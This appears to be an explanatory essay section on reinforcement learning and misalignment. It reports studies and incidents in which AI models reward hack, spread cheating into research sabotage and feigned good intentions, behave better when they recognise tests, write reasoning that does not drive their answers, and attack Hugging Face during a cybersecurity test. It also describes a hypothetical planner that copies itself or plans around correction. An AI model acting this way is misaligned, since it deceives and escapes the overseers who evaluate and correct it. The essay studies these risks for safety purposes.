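A policy can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

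Getting the coin and running to the right earned exactly the same reward in training, so further RL on the same levels could not have taught the agent the difference. More varied levels could teach it, since the agent missed the coin much less often when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. This remedy depends on the designers having thought of the distinction in advance.

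Byrnes expects this to matter more for capable planners, because such an agent judges a plan by its own learned estimate of value, and the real reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. For a plan such as copying itself to another computer, the correction would come too late. At present, developers fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. He argues that this will stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. His claim about planners is an extrapolation to agents that nobody has built, but Langosco and colleagues did observe its premise, that learned goals can differ from the reward, in CoinRun.

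### Misconduct in recent language models

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward hacking can spread to other kinds of misconduct. Researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from the company's own training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious requests and feign good intentions, and in one test it tried to sabotage research code 12% of the time, although the training rewarded none of this behaviour. Later preference training improved its behaviour in ordinary conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it acted as an agent.

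When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that the other misconduct came from associations in the pretraining text, where people who cheat tend to do other bad things as well. If so, the experiment fits the elicitation view, but that view is not reassuring, because a human-like model can resemble a dishonest human. The researchers had given the model the information about cheating and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in normal training.

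Stronger training can also make misconduct harder to detect. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tracked how often a model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. In one OpenAI run, these mentions became more common as RL continued. The study also found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were in a test. If misconduct in tests falls, the model may therefore have improved, or it may only be recognising tests more often.

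Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, reported this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not treat its estimates as robust. Counting a cheated task as a success makes the estimate too high, but counting it as a failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating. The same problem affects any pass@k comparison between a base model and an RL-trained model that cheats more often.

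OpenAI checks a model's conduct mainly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Pachocki says that OpenAI rewards the outcome and avoids grading the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. He also reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at controlling their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

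An outcome reward gives the model no incentive to use its written reasoning either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting off a model's reasoning after each token and making it answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its original answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens, they compute

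$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where JS measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A score near zero means that the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began to reason.

In one experiment, training Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle improved accuracy. But a score for how much the written reasoning mattered to the answer fell on 19 of the 40, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On puzzles where the reasoning ended up mattering little, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much. The score rose reliably only where accuracy gained more than 50 points, perhaps because those puzzles could not be solved without working through the steps. Frontier models face harder problems than these puzzles, so their reasoning may matter more to their answers.

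Yu and colleagues' results show that a model's reasoning text can stay readable while having little to do with its answer. This weakens one argument that imitation still dominates in current models, which is that their reasoning is in readable English even though an outcome reward doesn't depend on readability.

Two remedies worked. The first was to add a reward for reasoning that affects the answer. This raised the score without reducing accuracy, but it puts training pressure on the reasoning itself, which OpenAI tries to avoid. The second was a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before RL, which does not change the RL reward.

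### Pauses in training

In 2026, developers began to interrupt RL training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the RL training intended for deployment of its latest models. Its September post *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI, covering training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

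The pauses are good evidence of what developers feared but weaker evidence of what RL does. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. That resembles reward hacking, but it happened in an evaluation, and no one has published a comparison with the same model before RL. Pachocki notes that the agents did not try to manipulate people, though they did cross other boundaries, against the spirit of their training. He wrote in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

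### Limits based on pretraining

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, November 2026) reported that Pachocki wanted rival developers to agree on limits that they would not cross with their most powerful models. OpenAI's own statement confirms this, but it is a proposal, not a plan to stop any particular training run. OpenAI proposes common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which would hold until developers reached a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. Stanciuc notes that the statement gives no first limit or starting date.

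OpenAI also published scores for its own models for the first time. The scores are log-perplexity, the average surprise per token, on a held-out part of the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce important mathematical results 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. The essay predicts further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, which correspond to a probability of about 50%. This prediction extends a pattern that no theory explains, and it does not specify which abilities would appear.

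A limit of this kind makes sense on the elicitation view, because capping pretraining would cap what RL could bring out, but it would miss any capability that RL adds. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, makes the objection more forcefully in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and he concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

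This doesn't show that RL created the new abilities, since GPT-4 may have learned them in pretraining and they may have taken three years to bring out. But a limit on perplexity would have captured almost none of that progress. Shen and colleagues' chess models showed the same pattern on a small scale, as their success rates kept rising during RL from a fixed pretraining loss. The proposal's unspecified "other measurements" would therefore have to include something that tracks RL, such as its compute or repeated tests of ability during training.

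The graph may also mislead. OpenAI admits that different datasets make scores hard to compare, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have affected the older scores. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Microsoft has since reported that its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokens, which is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If the two companies also published what each model could do before and after RL, outsiders could see how different post-training can make two models that predict text about equally well.
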